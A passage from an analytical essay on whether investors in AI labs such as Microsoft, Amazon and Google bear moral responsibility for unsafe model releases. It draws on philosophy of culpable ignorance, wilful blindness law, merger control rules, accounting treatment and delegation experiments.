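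Clarke makes an exception for people who are responsible for their own inability to act. If John had put the sharks in the water the day before so that nobody could save a drowning child, he could still be responsible for the child's death. Likewise, S cannot use the threat of a walkout as an excuse if it encouraged the staff to make that threat.

An investor may also have help it doesn't know about. In Clarke's "Baited Sharks", a marine biologist would have lured the sharks away if John had started swimming, so John could have saved the child after all. Similarly, an investor that expects the whole staff to oppose it may not know that the lab's safety researchers are waiting for someone to object. It should try to find out whether it has such support before deciding that a veto is hopeless.

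In these examples John was certain either to fail or to succeed if he acted, but investors have to deal in probabilities. With the earlier figures, a successful intervention is worth $50 million and a veto costs S $5 million, so the veto is worth trying if it has more than a 10% chance of success. Suppose it has a 60% chance of working and a 40% chance of failing and causing a walkout. Its expected benefit is $30 million, or $25 million after S's costs. But if a walkout would reduce the value of S's stake by more than $62.5 million, S's expected loss from the walkout would exceed that $25 million. An investor with a stake worth billions could easily lose $62.5 million in a walkout.

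S might then have a good reason not to use its veto, but it could still ask the managers privately to delay the release until the tests are finished. If the request had a 25% chance of success, cost $100,000 and carried no risk of a walkout, its expected benefit would be $12.5 million. S could also show the incomplete test report to the other investors, or ask the board to hear from the engineers who ran the tests. An investor that did none of these things could not defend its silence by showing that a veto would have failed.

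## What backers know, and whether ignorance excuses them

An investor that did nothing about a dangerous release may say nobody told it about the danger. Whether this is a good defence depends on what the investor could have found out and why it didn't.

### How information reaches a backer

A backer with a director or an observer on the board can read the board's papers. In December 2023 OpenAI announced that an internal Safety Advisory Group would review safety reports on its most advanced models and send them to the company's leaders and directors at the same time. The leaders would decide whether to release a model, but the directors could reverse the decision, according to ETV Bharat. If OpenAI put these reports in its ordinary board papers, Microsoft's observer could have read about a model's dangers before its release.

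OpenAI announced a Safety and Security Committee of directors in May 2024 to oversee major releases, according to OpenAI's *Paris summit update on voluntary commitments* (2025). When a board moves this work to a committee, a board observer can lose access to it, because a right to attend board meetings doesn't always cover committee meetings.

An observer also learns only what managers tell the board. Tasha McCauley, one of the directors who dismissed Sam Altman, testified that "we had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", according to Piedmont Exedra. A backer in that boardroom would have had the same doubtful information.

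Contractual reports have a different weakness. A description of how a lab tests its models doesn't reveal that the lab skipped a test last week, and a quarterly report may arrive after the lab has released the model.

A backer learns most from early access to a model, because early access lets the backer run its own tests. OpenAI shared GPT-4 with Microsoft in the summer of 2022, more than six months before releasing it to the public. OpenAI also reportedly warned Microsoft to go slowly in adding GPT-4 to its search engine, Bing, because the model might give inaccurate and unpredictable answers (Warren, *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about Bing's bizarre AI responses*). Outsiders can't easily tell how far such access goes. *OpenAI-Microsoft partnership*, a post on an online forum, called Microsoft's access to OpenAI's models "very unclear".

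Information can also reach a backer without reaching anyone there who could act on it. In the invented case, Backer T's engineers noticed that the testing jobs had stopped early, but the executives who could call the lab may never have heard about it. T is still responsible for having some way to pass on such news. A backer that can follow a lab's weekly revenue, as one in the FTC study did, can clearly get information to its executives when it thinks they need it.

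### The Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft could also learn about OpenAI's models through the two companies' joint Deployment Safety Board. According to Microsoft's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023), the companies set up the board's procedures in 2021 and agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model was first released or used in a product. Staff from both companies documented how they had identified, measured and reduced the risks, sometimes with help from outside evaluators. The board reviewed GPT-4 and several other models. Microsoft then carried out its own review of the finished product.

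In its account, Microsoft doesn't name the board's members, give the number from each company or explain what happened when they disagreed, so it is hard to know how much power the board gave Microsoft. It had much the same veto as Backer S if a release needed both companies' agreement, but only the information if the members just gave advice. Either way, Microsoft could hardly claim ignorance of documents its own staff had helped to write.

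Microsoft caused the best-known failure of the process in 2022, when it tested GPT-4 through Bing on users in India who did not know they were using it. OpenAI had advised against the test, according to a New Yorker investigation summarised in Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. Microsoft first denied that the test had used GPT-4, then confirmed it. In 2023 the company had said only that it began testing a chat feature in India in late 2020 with "earlier models", according to Semafor's *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot Sydney*.

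Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, testified in the Musk trial that Microsoft had deployed the model in the India test before the Deployment Safety Board evaluated it, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. She didn't think this model was a huge risk, but she wanted the companies to follow their safety procedures reliably before the technology became more powerful. Courthouse News' *AI safety gets spotlight in Musk OpenAI feud* reports that she took the deployment as a sign that OpenAI was not upholding its safety processes.

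Microsoft can hardly claim ignorance, because it ran the test itself. At most, the Bing team might not have known about a review that others at Microsoft had helped design. That would excuse some of the team's members, but not the company, which should have told them.

OpenAI's managers may have avoided the board too. Mira Murati testified that Altman had been untruthful about whether a new model needed the board's review, according to Particle's *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review*. Musk's lawyer also contended that Altman released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one. If so, Microsoft had a better excuse for that release than for the India test, because the board couldn't assess a model that nobody had submitted to it.

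It is unclear whether the board still operates. One lawsuit alleges that Microsoft approved GPT-4o in 2024 knowing that OpenAI had cut the model's tests short. If so, Microsoft was still approving models that year. In February 2025, OpenAI described its own advisory group and the directors' committee as overseeing releases. The two companies have renegotiated their partnership twice since then, and OpenAI now buys computing from several of Microsoft's competitors, so it has less reason to submit its models to Microsoft for review.

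### The earlier failure to inquire

In *Culpable Ignorance* (1983), the philosopher Holly Smith discusses a doctor who gives a premature baby too much oxygen and damages its eyesight. The doctor doesn't know that the treatment is harmful, but would have known if he had read the latest issue of his medical journal. Smith calls his failure to read it a "benighting act" because it leaves him ignorant of the harm when he later treats the baby.

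The doctor is clearly to blame for not reading the journal. It is harder to explain why he should also be to blame for the injury, since he was trying to help the baby when he caused it. Another doctor might neglect the same journal and never treat a premature baby. If blame depends only on the benighting act, which here is the failure to read the journal, the two doctors are equally to blame.

The same reasoning applies to an investor that has a right to see test reports and never asks for them. It is at fault for not asking, even if every test turns out to be complete. This also answers the worry that judging investors by what they know rewards those who avoid finding out.

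But nobody can investigate everything, so S has to weigh the value of an answer against its cost. Suppose S thinks there is a 10% chance that the lab's tests are incomplete, and that getting an honest answer would cost $20,000. By the earlier figures, a veto is worth $42.5 million after S's costs if the tests are incomplete. The answer is worth 10% of that, or $4.25 million, to people the release might harm, provided S would act on it. S ought to ask even if the chance were only one in 2,000, because the answer would still be worth $21,250.

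By contrast, Fund P's letter to the board is worth only $40,000 after costs, so with the same 10% suspicion, an answer would be worth $4,000. P has no duty to spend $20,000 to get one. Investors with more power therefore have a stronger duty to find out, as well as a stronger duty to act, so S can be more to blame than P even if they are equally ignorant.

### The sceptical argument

Gideon Rosen and Michael Zimmerman have argued that ignorance excuses people far more often than we think. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

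1. Someone who does wrong out of ignorance is to blame only if they are to blame for their ignorance.
2. They are to blame for their ignorance only if it comes from something earlier for which they are to blame.
3. If they didn't know that the earlier thing was wrong, the first two steps apply to that as well.
4. So blame has to begin with someone who did wrong while knowing that it was wrong.

Zimmerman concluded that people are rarely to blame for what they do in ignorance. Rosen concluded that we should seldom be sure anyone is to blame, because we can seldom tell whether someone knowingly did wrong or had talked themselves into thinking it was all right.

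Suppose the partner at S in charge of the investment never opens the test report because she sincerely believes that safety is the lab's business. She has never thought it wrong to leave the report unread. On this argument, she isn't to blame for the release, even if she looks careless.

William FitzPatrick replied in *Moral Responsibility and Normative Ignorance* (2008) that the chain doesn't have to end in deliberate wrongdoing. He argued that people can be to blame for their ignorance if they could reasonably have been expected to avoid it and failed to because of vices such as arrogance, laziness or a lack of curiosity. One of his examples is Mr Potter, the ruthless businessman in the film *It's a Wonderful Life*, who sees nothing wrong with how he treats people. Potter has had plenty of chances to reconsider but has been too sure of himself to take them.

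A sceptic can ask whether Potter ever knowingly chose to become arrogant, and if he didn't, the sceptic can repeat the argument about his arrogance. But FitzPatrick's reply is convincing when applied to professional investors, who already accept that they have to look into a company before and after investing in it. A partner who checks a lab's revenue every week can't reasonably complain about being expected to open its test report. The sceptical argument also concerns only past blame. If S learns today that it has been ignoring the reports, it has a duty to start reading them, whether or not it was to blame before.

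### Wilful blindness

Lawyers call deliberate ignorance wilful blindness. The leading American definition comes from a patent case, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011). Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, bought a deep fryer made by SEB and copied everything except its cosmetic features. It then asked an American lawyer whether it had the right to sell its own fryer, but didn't mention the copying, according to Foley & Lardner's *Supreme Court Says Willful Blindness Can Satisfy Knowledge Requirement For Induced Infringement*. The lawyer therefore had little reason to look for SEB's patent.

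Pentalpha was liable for leading others to infringe the patent only if it knew about the infringement. The U.S. Supreme Court held that wilful blindness could take the place of knowledge if the defendant believed there was a high probability that a fact existed and took deliberate actions to avoid learning that fact. The Court chose these two requirements so that recklessness and negligence would not be enough.

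The table applies these distinctions to S and the missing tests.

| S's state of mind | What S believes and does |
|---|---|
| Knowledge | Reads that half the results are missing |
| Wilful blindness | Thinks the tests are probably incomplete and tells the lab not to send the report |
| Recklessness | Sees a serious risk that they are incomplete and lets the release go ahead anyway |
| Negligence | Never thinks about the tests, though a careful investor would have |
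| Innocent ignorance | Asks, and receives a convincing forgery |

The Court would accept only knowledge or wilful blindness. Moral blame extends further, because S also wrongs the people at risk if it sees the danger and carries on, and it may wrong them if it never thinks about the danger. The Court's test still identifies the worst kind of ignorance. S can't improve its moral position by avoiding the report when its only reason is that it expects to learn something that would oblige it to act.

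A fund is wilfully blind only if it already suspected something, so it would be unfair to accuse one of this for turning down an observer seat because it had nobody to fill it, even if an observer would have learned about the missing tests.

### What observers learn and what they owe

Investors sometimes make observer rights a condition of investing when they can't have a director on the board, according to the law firm Troutman (2019). An observer has far fewer legal duties than a director. The main American decision on this is *Obasi Investment Ltd v. Tibet Pharmaceuticals, Inc.* (2019), from the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court.

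Tibet Pharmaceuticals, which controlled a Chinese maker of traditional medicines, offered its shares to the public. In its registration statement, the document that describes a company to investors before a share sale, Tibet disclosed a long-term loan to the medicine maker but not that the medicine maker had defaulted and was under a court judgment to repay it within 60 days. A bank later auctioned off the medicine maker's assets, and Tibet's share price collapsed. Buyers sued several people, including two non-voting board observers, Hayden Zou and L. McCarthy Downs. Tibet had warned in the registration statement that observers might "significantly influence the outcome of matters submitted to the Board".

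Under a 1933 law, directors can be liable for false or missing information in a registration statement even if they didn't mean to deceive anyone. The law also covers people named in the statement as "performing similar functions". The court decided by two votes to one that the observers did not perform similar functions. They had no vote on the board, and shareholders couldn't remove them by voting. They also represented the investment bank that had chosen them, so they had no duty of loyalty to Tibet's shareholders. The majority compared them to an outside analyst with a good reputation, who may greatly influence a board without being anything like a director.

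Judge Cowen dissented, arguing that the majority had read "similar" too narrowly, as if it meant "identical". The court considered only one section of one law, and looked only at how the registration statement described the observers. It noted that the buyers could have sued under other laws, including those against fraud. Proskauer's *Third Circuit Discusses Important Differences Between Board Observers and Directors* (2019) suggests that the reasoning may apply to observers more widely, while Kramer Levin's *Avoiding Board Observer Liability Under Section 11 of the Securities Act* cautions that the law on observers is not well developed.

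A board observer who hears that a lab has skipped a test may have no legal duty to object, whereas a director has a duty to monitor the company. But that doesn't morally excuse the backer. Observers attend on the backer's behalf, so the backer can learn what they learn, and it may have leverage that they personally lack. A confidentiality agreement might stop an observer from warning the public, but it would not normally stop them from questioning the managers at the meeting.

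### General and specific knowledge

Even a passive funder knows something about the danger. Anthropic's prospectus lists risks including cyberattacks, blackmail by uncontrolled models and uncertainty over how the company will keep its models from causing harm, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi. It also mentions existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival, though thezvi complains that the mention is brief and plays down the danger. A brief warning is easy to miss among pages of routine legal language, but a professional investor is supposed to read those pages, so Fund P can't say it had no idea that an AI lab might do serious harm.

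This general knowledge is enough to give P some duties, such as considering whether to invest and how to vote on the directors. But P can't tell from it which release to object to. To know that, P would need specific information, for example that the managers had cut short a particular model's tests, and normally only insiders learn this in time.

The public may learn of concerns about a model's safety testing only after its release, as happened with GPT-4o. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly squeezed through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* reports that OpenAI fitted the tests into a single week, and quotes an insider's claim that staff "planned the launch after-party prior to knowing if it was safe to launch". OpenAI denied cutting corners, and a member of its testing team said that they had completed all the tests on a compressed schedule. An investor without inside information could not have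 weighed these accounts before the launch.

Ignorance of a skipped test is therefore a good excuse for P but usually not for S. The general warning makes S's position worse, because an investor that knows a product could be catastrophic has more reason to check the tests. Specific knowledge can also become public. OpenAI has conceded that it could have responded sooner to the warning signs before the July attack, so any of its investors can now ask what it has changed.

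### Antitrust law and technical difficulty

Insiders may reply that they understand less than people assume. Competition law limits what rivals can tell each other, and Microsoft and Google build models that compete with those of labs they fund. According to Tweakers, Apple dropped its plan to take an observer seat at OpenAI when Microsoft gave up its own. The Morning Context's *Microsoft and Apple drop OpenAI board seats amid regulatory heat* (2024) links both decisions to antitrust scrutiny. A backer that gives up a seat for this reason isn't wilfully blind, because it isn't trying to avoid an unwelcome fact.

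Competition law is a real obstacle to sharing test reports, since a report can reveal a rival's capabilities and release date. But a backer could have a small team read the report and forbid them to discuss it with colleagues who build competing models. OpenAI planned to brief Microsoft and Apple in place of the seats, so the companies evidently expected to keep sharing some information. It would be strange if competition law allowed a backer to follow a lab's weekly revenue but not to ask whether the lab had finished its safety tests.

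Technical difficulty excuses ignorance on some questions more than on others. OpenAI's staff misjudged the alert in June, and an observer with a background in finance would hardly have done better. But anyone can understand whether a test has been finished. Strategic backers also have experts who can interpret the results. Since 2018, Microsoft has had a team that attacks AI systems to find their flaws, and it worked with OpenAI on testing GPT-4 before Bing Chat came out. A small fund with an observer seat has no such team, but it could pay an outside evaluator to read the report.

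Sometimes an insider asks and still doesn't find out. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, Nadella asked the people who knew why. He could only suggest that jealousy or miscommunication might have played a part, according to California Insider's *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership With OpenAI*. Because he had asked, he was not to blame for his ignorance. But he knew that he lacked an explanation, and Microsoft could have asked for an investigation before the board reinstated Altman while still reassuring its customers and offering OpenAI's staff jobs.

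## Whether giving up control gives up responsibility

An investor with a seat in the boardroom cannot easily claim that it didn't know what the lab was doing. Microsoft gave up its observer seat at OpenAI in July 2024. Amazon and Google never took one at Anthropic, and their shares carry no ordinary voting rights. Can an investor still be to blame for not stopping a dangerous release if it chose not to have the power to stop one?

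### How the backers came to hold so little

When Microsoft left OpenAI's boardroom, it said it no longer needed the seat because it trusted the company's direction. It cited OpenAI's partnerships with other companies, its innovations and its growing number of customers, according to Tweakers.

That explanation may be true, but it leaves out the regulators. Less than two weeks earlier, Margrethe Vestager, then the European Union's competition commissioner, had said that Microsoft did not control OpenAI but that her staff would keep looking at the partnership. British and American authorities were examining it too. A company that wants to show it doesn't control another has a good reason to leave the other's boardroom, even if it trusts the people there.

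Amazon had no seat on Anthropic's board when it doubled its investment to $8 billion in November 2024, according to Investor.bg's *Amazon ще инвестира още 4 млрд. долара в Anthropic*. Two years later, after investing many billions more, it still had neither a seat nor an observer, as NDTV Profit reported from the prospectus. Google had no votes, board seats or observer, and could own no more than 15% of Anthropic, according to Data Center Dynamics (14.99%, according to Infobae).

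A 12% cap on Amazon's stake applies when its convertible notes turn into shares, yet Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic after the listing. The two percentages almost certainly use different totals. According to figures that capefearadvisors took from the final prospectus, notes converted into 293 million shares at the listing, which brought Amazon's holding to 1,936 million of 13,220 million outstanding shares. Without the converted shares, Amazon would have had 1,644 million, or 12.4% of that total. If the cap used the same total, Amazon would already have been over it and none of the notes could have converted.

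The cap must therefore be based on a larger total. If the conversion reached the cap exactly, that total is 1,936 million divided by 0.12, or about 16.1 billion shares. Anthropic's count rises to 18.1 billion if it includes every share the company may still have to issue, for instance to employees with options. The total used for the cap probably includes some of those shares but not all.

Amazon kept the rest of its notes, which could become another 1,548 million shares. The notes convert at the end of each quarter if there is room under the cap, and otherwise Anthropic repays them in cash when they fall due. Amazon gave up no votes by declining to waive the cap, because the extra shares wouldn't have had any. It also gave up little of its exposure to Anthropic's success. Protos' *Amazon cash burn accelerates as it waits to sell Anthropic shares* valued the shares and notes together at $386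 billion in early December 2026.

The backers also set conditions on their money. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie its later payments to revenue targets. Amazon agreed to lend up to $15 billion in $5 billion steps as Anthropic reaches computing-capacity milestones. Anthropic blacked out the targets in the published contracts, but a backer that wanted no influence over Anthropic would not have asked for any.

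### The British test of material influence

Merger control may be one reason investors hold so little formal power. Competition authorities can review a deal even if nobody buys a whole company. In Britain, a deal can qualify if it gives one company "material influence" over another's policy, which includes its strategic direction and how it sets and pursues its commercial aims. The Competition and Markets Authority considers votes, board seats and other ties, such as loans and supply contracts. It generally presumes that a holder of more than 25% of the votes has material influence, because that share is enough to block some major resolutions. It may also examine holdings of 15% or more.

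British law recognises two higher levels of control. A company has de facto control if it determines another's policy in practice, and a controlling interest if it has most of the votes. Moving up a level can count as a new merger.

The authority decided three cases about AI partnerships between September 2024 and March 2025, and opened a full investigation in none of them:

- **Amazon and Anthropic (September 2024).** Anthropic's British turnover was no more than £70 million and the two companies did not have a large enough combined share of any British market, so the authority lacked the power to investigate. It didn't have to decide whether Amazon had material influence.
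- **Google and Anthropic (November 2024).** The authority concluded that Google had not gained material influence.
- **Microsoft and OpenAI (March 2025).** It found that Microsoft had gained material influence in 2019 but had not since moved up to de facto control, so there was no new merger to review.

Amazon could not count on the same result today. Britain has raised the turnover threshold to £100 million, but Anthropic had revenue of $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, according to NDTV Profit, and would exceed the threshold if British customers accounted for just 1% of its sales. The authority would then have to assess how much influence Amazon had over Anthropic, and Amazon's lack of voting rights and board seats would help its case.

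American rules give investors a similar incentive. Companies must notify the government before buying large amounts of voting stock, but non-voting stock is generally exempt. Newsquawk's *Amazon (AMZN) invested USD 10bln in Anthropic non-voting preferred stock* notes that this form of investment has historically kept such deals out of formal merger review. Google also had reason for caution because the US Justice Department had once proposed making it sell its stakes in AI companies.

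Google's limit of 14.99% may have been chosen to stay below the 15% at which the British competition authority may examine a shareholding. There could also be another reason for the limit, because the authority looks mainly at votes and Google's shares have none.

These decisions don't settle whether a backer could have prevented a particular harm, because the test concerns commercial policy in general. A supplier might have too little influence to count under merger law but still be able to delay one release by refusing to sell the model.

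### Accounting, mission and liability

US accounting rules also normally require an investor with "significant influence" over a company to report its share of that company's profits and losses as its own. Accountants presume an investor has such influence if it owns at least 20% of the voting stock. Microsoft uses this method for OpenAI, so OpenAI's losses reduce Microsoft's profits.

Amazon instead lists its non-voting preferred stock in Anthropic among "non-marketable securities", according to Calcbench's *Amazon Offers Glimpse Into AI Investments* (2026), and can record a gain when a funding round shows that the stock is worth more. Nolan reports that Amazon booked pre-tax gains of $16.8 billion from Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026. Anthropic lost $80.7 billion in the first half of that year, mostly because its notes had risen in value. Lacking votes therefore gave Amazon a large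 accounting advantage, but nobody has shown that Amazon wanted non-voting stock for this reason, and the 20% presumption doesn't explain a 12% cap.

Anthropic had its own reasons for keeping votes away from its backers. It has long argued that its safety mission needs insulation from investors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the holders of Class N shares as mainly "strategic business partners". Those shares regain their votes when a partner sells them to an unaffiliated buyer, so Anthropic is evidently less worried about shareholders in general than about those that also supply it or compete with it. This supports the safety explanation, but competition authorities worry about the same companies, so the shares may also have been designed to address their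 concerns.

The cap looks more like Amazon's choice. Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that Amazon "has elected not to waive" it, and people can usually waive only limits meant to protect them.

Backers may also have wanted to avoid liability, since the law often treats passive investors more leniently than active ones. No public document shows that this influenced Microsoft, Amazon or Google, though a company would normally discuss such a reason only with its lawyers.

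Merger control is the best-supported reason for Microsoft's exit, but Anthropic's wish for independence is at least as good an explanation for Amazon's lack of voting rights. More than one reason could apply, since non-voting shares could suit Amazon's lawyers and accountants as well as Anthropic's founders.

### People who make themselves unable to help

Clarke thinks that a man who put sharks in the water can't use them as an excuse for leaving a child to drown. By the same reasoning, an investor that gives away its veto can't later use the lack of one as an excuse.

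In *'Ought' Conversationally Implies 'Can'* (1984), the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong describes a man, Adams, who promises to meet Brown at six o'clock. At five, Adams goes to a cinema more than an hour away, knowing he cannot get back in time. Sinnott-Armstrong thinks Adams still ought to meet Brown at six, because otherwise people could escape their duties just by making them impossible to perform.

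Philosophers who believe that nobody can have a duty to do the impossible say instead that Adams broke his duty at five, by going to the film, and that by six he no longer had that duty. Both sides agree that he is to blame but disagree about when he did wrong. The second account is more practical for investors because it focuses on the day an investor gave up its power and what it knew then.

Manuel Vargas, in *The Trouble with Tracing* (2005), shows why that knowledge matters. His character Jeff decides as a teenager to become a jerk because he thinks it will make him popular. Years later, as a manager, he dismisses some employees cruelly, without noticing anything wrong with how he does it. Tracing his blame back to his teenage decision is difficult because he could hardly have foreseen those dismissals at that age.

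An investor that gave up a veto over a lab in 2016, when the lab had only a few research projects, might be in Jeff's position. One that gave up its veto in 2026 could not plausibly say that it hadn't imagined a dangerous model. It could be to blame for an accident without having foreseen that particular one, just as Adams was to blame for leaving Brown there even though he didn't know what Brown would do while waiting.

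### Handing power to someone better placed

Giving up power can also be the responsible thing to do. A man who knows he is going to drink hands his car keys to a sober friend so that he can't drive home drunk. An investor that competes with a lab, or needs the revenue from its next model, might have a similar reason to hand its veto to an independent trust.

Suppose Backer S is considering giving up its veto before the release in the invented case, where stopping the release is worth $50 million to the public. The value of the veto depends on how likely its holder is to notice the missing tests, to object if it notices them, and to stop the release if it objects.

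| Who holds the veto | Notices | Objects | Succeeds | Overall chance | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S, reluctant to lose revenue | 50% | 40% | 95% | 19% | $9.5 million |
| S, always willing to object | 50% | 100% | 95% | 47.5% | $23.75 million |
| A trust that receives the test reports | 80% | 90% | 90% | 64.8% | $32.4 million |
| A trust that does not receive them | 10% | 90% | 90% | 8.1% | $4.05 million |
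| The lab's managers | 100% | 0% | – | 0% | $0 |

S should compare the trust with the second row rather than the first. S could overcome its reluctance, so it can't justify giving the veto to a mediocre trustee by saying that it would have behaved even worse itself. The well-informed trust passes this stricter comparison, but the trust without reports fails it, even though its trustees are just as honest and independent. Returning the veto to the managers also fails, because it leaves the public with no protection.

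This suggests that an investor that gives up a power shares responsibility for a later harm if it could foresee that kind of danger and had no good reason to think the new holder would guard against it at least as well. The power must also have had a real chance of preventing the harm, because giving up a useless right leaves no one less protected. The investor does not share responsibility if keeping the power would have been too great a burden.

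Motive matters less to the rule than we might expect. If S gives its veto to an excellent trust purely to avoid lawsuits, S deserves no praise, but the public is better off and S is not to blame if the trust makes an honest mistake. If S returns the veto to managers it knows are careless, and does so to escape blame for what they do, its motive makes the wrong worse, and S is about as culpable as an investor that keeps its veto and deliberately doesn't use it. Motive is also useful evidence, because an investor that only wants to escape blame has little reason to check who receives the power.

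S may also have good reasons unrelated to safety for giving up a veto, such as a demand from a competition authority. That would excuse S for losing the veto, but if S were asked who should hold it instead, it would not excuse S for failing to suggest a suitable holder.

An investor that gives up a veto resembles a lifeguard who leaves in the middle of a shift, because people may be relying on it. An investor that never accepted a veto has abandoned nobody. But if it declines the veto and still supplies billions of dollars, it has helped to build the lab and ought to make sure that somebody is overseeing it.

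### Applying the rule to Microsoft, Amazon and Google

When Microsoft gave up its observer seat, nobody else received it. But the seat had no vote, OpenAI had recently set up a safety committee of directors, and Microsoft kept its supply contract and its regular contact with the company. So leaving probably added little to Microsoft's responsibility, and it took little away because Microsoft was still responsible for how it used its remaining leverage.

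Amazon and Google can point to the independent trust that chooses most of Anthropic's directors. This answer is fairly good, and better than any Microsoft could give in 2024. An independent trustee is less likely than Amazon to object to a release because it threatens Amazon's products, or to tolerate one because it will bring in cloud revenue.

But choosing directors is very different from reviewing a release. thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, judged that the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The founders also have a majority of ordinary votes, and two of them run the company. To that extent, the founders hold the power that Amazon and Google lack, which would have been a check on the founders' own decisions. Amazon and Google could have asked for the trust to receive safety reports and have staff who can interpret them, without seeking votes themselves.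 It is not publicly known whether they did.

Amazon's refusal to waive its cap makes no difference under the rule. Converting the notes would have given Amazon more non-voting shares but no new way to stop a release, so Amazon cannot cite the cap as evidence that it stepped back from the lab.

### Experiments on delegation

Economists have tested whether people escape blame by letting others decide, using games in which one person can divide money unfairly or leave the decision to someone else.

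In *Self-Interest through Delegation* (2010), John Hamman, George Loewenstein and Roberto Weber had some participants repeatedly divide $10 between themselves and a passive recipient. Others had to hire an agent to make the division. Agents earned money by being hired, so they competed for the job, and participants could switch to an agent who shared less. Recipients received significantly less when agents made the decisions, in many cases close to nothing. The participants who hired the agents could get a selfish result without choosing it directly.

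For *Shifting the Blame* (2012), Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher put participants in groups of four. Player A could choose a fair division, which gave everyone 5 points, or an unfair one, which gave A and B 9 points each and the two other players 1 point each. A could also leave the choice to B. Afterwards, one of the two other players could give up 1 point to take away up to 7 points from A and B.

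Punishment fell mostly on A when A chose the unfair division directly, and mostly on B when A delegated and B chose it. More than half of the As delegated when the others could punish them, but fewer than a fifth did when the others could not. Avoiding blame was evidently an important reason for delegating.

In *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary* (2013), Regine Oexl and Zachary Grossman removed the fair option that B had in that experiment. B, the intermediary, could choose only between two unfair divisions, so A ruled out a fair result by delegating. The players still punished A less than if A had chosen an unfair division directly, and A ended up with more money. They also punished B more than when A made the choice, although B could not have treated them fairly. This extra punishment disappeared when B could only start a random draw between the two divisions.

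These results show whom people blame, which is different from who deserves it. In Oexl and Grossman's study, for example, players punished the intermediary for an unfairness that A had made inevitable. If the public similarly blames only a lab's managers for an accident, that is poor evidence that the lab's backers did nothing wrong.

The experiments also give reason for suspicion when an investor hands over power just as the risk of blame is rising. But the players were strangers dividing small sums. Delegating had no other obvious advantage for them, whereas Microsoft had to deal with competition authorities on two continents. A large company may also find it harder to escape notice than a laboratory player, since journalists and courts can investigate what it knew.

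Amazon cannot dismiss Anthropic's trustees for being too cautious, and the trustees are not supposed to profit from a release, so they do not face the competition that rewarded selfish agents in Hamman's study. The founders are closer to Player B, because they gain from a successful launch along with their backers. An investor that wants its lack of votes to protect the public should therefore care a lot about how much of the decision belongs to the trustees and how much to the founders.

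## Investors who control a lab only together

Amazon and Google could put far more pressure on Anthropic by both refusing to sell an unsafe Claude model than either could alone. This is a loose form of joint control, meaning control that several investors have together but not individually. After an accident, each could truthfully say that it could not have stopped the release by itself. If that were a good excuse, investors could escape responsibility by dividing their power into small enough pieces.

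### Two buttons

In *How to Be Responsible for Something Without Causing It*, Sartorio (2004) describes a leak at a chemical plant. The plant will explode unless two workers in different rooms press their buttons at the same moment. Both know what they are supposed to do but have no time to contact each other. Each decides to go on reading a magazine, and the plant explodes.

Two workers could have prevented an explosion only by both pressing their buttons, and neither did. The philosopher Sartorio argues that both are responsible, even though neither could have prevented it alone. If each worker's negligence excused the other, nobody would be responsible for an explosion that happened only because both behaved badly.

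In a second version, a machine is supposed to press the other button, but the button jams. Sartorio thinks the remaining worker, like the man who didn't know about the sharks, is then responsible for not trying, but not for the explosion.

Sartorio also denies that either worker's failure caused the explosion. In the jammed version, pressing the first button would have achieved nothing, so failing to press it caused nothing. She sees no reason why the first worker should cause more when a person fails to press the second button than when a machine does. On her account, the explosion happened because the two buttons didn't go down together, and each worker is responsible for that joint failure. She doesn't fully explain why a mechanical fault excuses the first worker when another person's failure does not, and she still treats cases like this as puzzles (Sartorio 2023).

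Investors can fail to object for good reasons as well as bad ones. Suppose two investors can stop a release only if both object. If both ignore the missing tests, they are like the two workers. If the managers deceived the second investor with a forged report, its silence is more like the jammed button, and the first investor seems to have a better excuse. But unlike the workers, who had only two seconds, the first investor had time to tell the second about the missing tests, which might have been enough to get the second to object.

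### Outcomes for which nobody is responsible

Braham and van Hees, in *Voids or Fragmentation*, use the term "responsibility void" for an outcome that several people's actions produce but none of them is responsible for. In one of their examples, two friends agree to meet but forget to say where. Each has to guess between two equally likely places, and they guess differently. Neither is responsible for the missed meeting, because neither had a better option.

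A void could also arise from the way investors vote. Suppose three investors must decide whether a model has passed its tests for hacking, deception and staying within its permissions. The lab may release the model if, for each test, a majority thinks the model passed. The first investor thinks the model failed only the hacking test, the second only the deception test and the third only the permissions test. All three oppose the release. But for each test, two of the three think the model passed, so the release goes ahead.

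The philosopher Philip Pettit has argued that, in cases with this structure, no member of the group can be held responsible for the decision. *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (Braham and van Hees, 2009) calls such conclusions "too quick". For instance, the three investors might be to blame for agreeing to vote test by test if they could have foreseen the result.

Investors who stay silent can still be responsible for the outcome. Braham and van Hees hold that people are responsible for an outcome if they can act on their own judgement, their conduct contributed to it, and they had a reasonable way to avoid contributing. They count someone's conduct as a contribution if it was a necessary part of some set of conditions that was enough to produce the outcome. Suppose a release goes ahead whenever at least three of five investors stay silent, and all five do. Any three silences are enough,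 and each investor's silence is a necessary part of some group of three. Each investor could also have objected. On this account, all five are therefore responsible, even though none could have changed the result alone.

Braham and van Hees also prove that a large class of procedures in which nobody can dictate the outcome can avoid voids only if they allow fragmentation. Fragmentation means that different people are responsible for different features of the outcome. For example, five investors might approve a hurried release with weak safeguards, some because they wanted speed and others because they wanted fewer restrictions on users. It might then be hard to find anyone responsible for the whole decision.

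### Two ways to measure an investor's part

Suppose five investors each own 20% of a lab, and their contract lets holders of 60% block a release. Three of them must object to stop it. The managers have cut the safety tests short, as in the earlier case.

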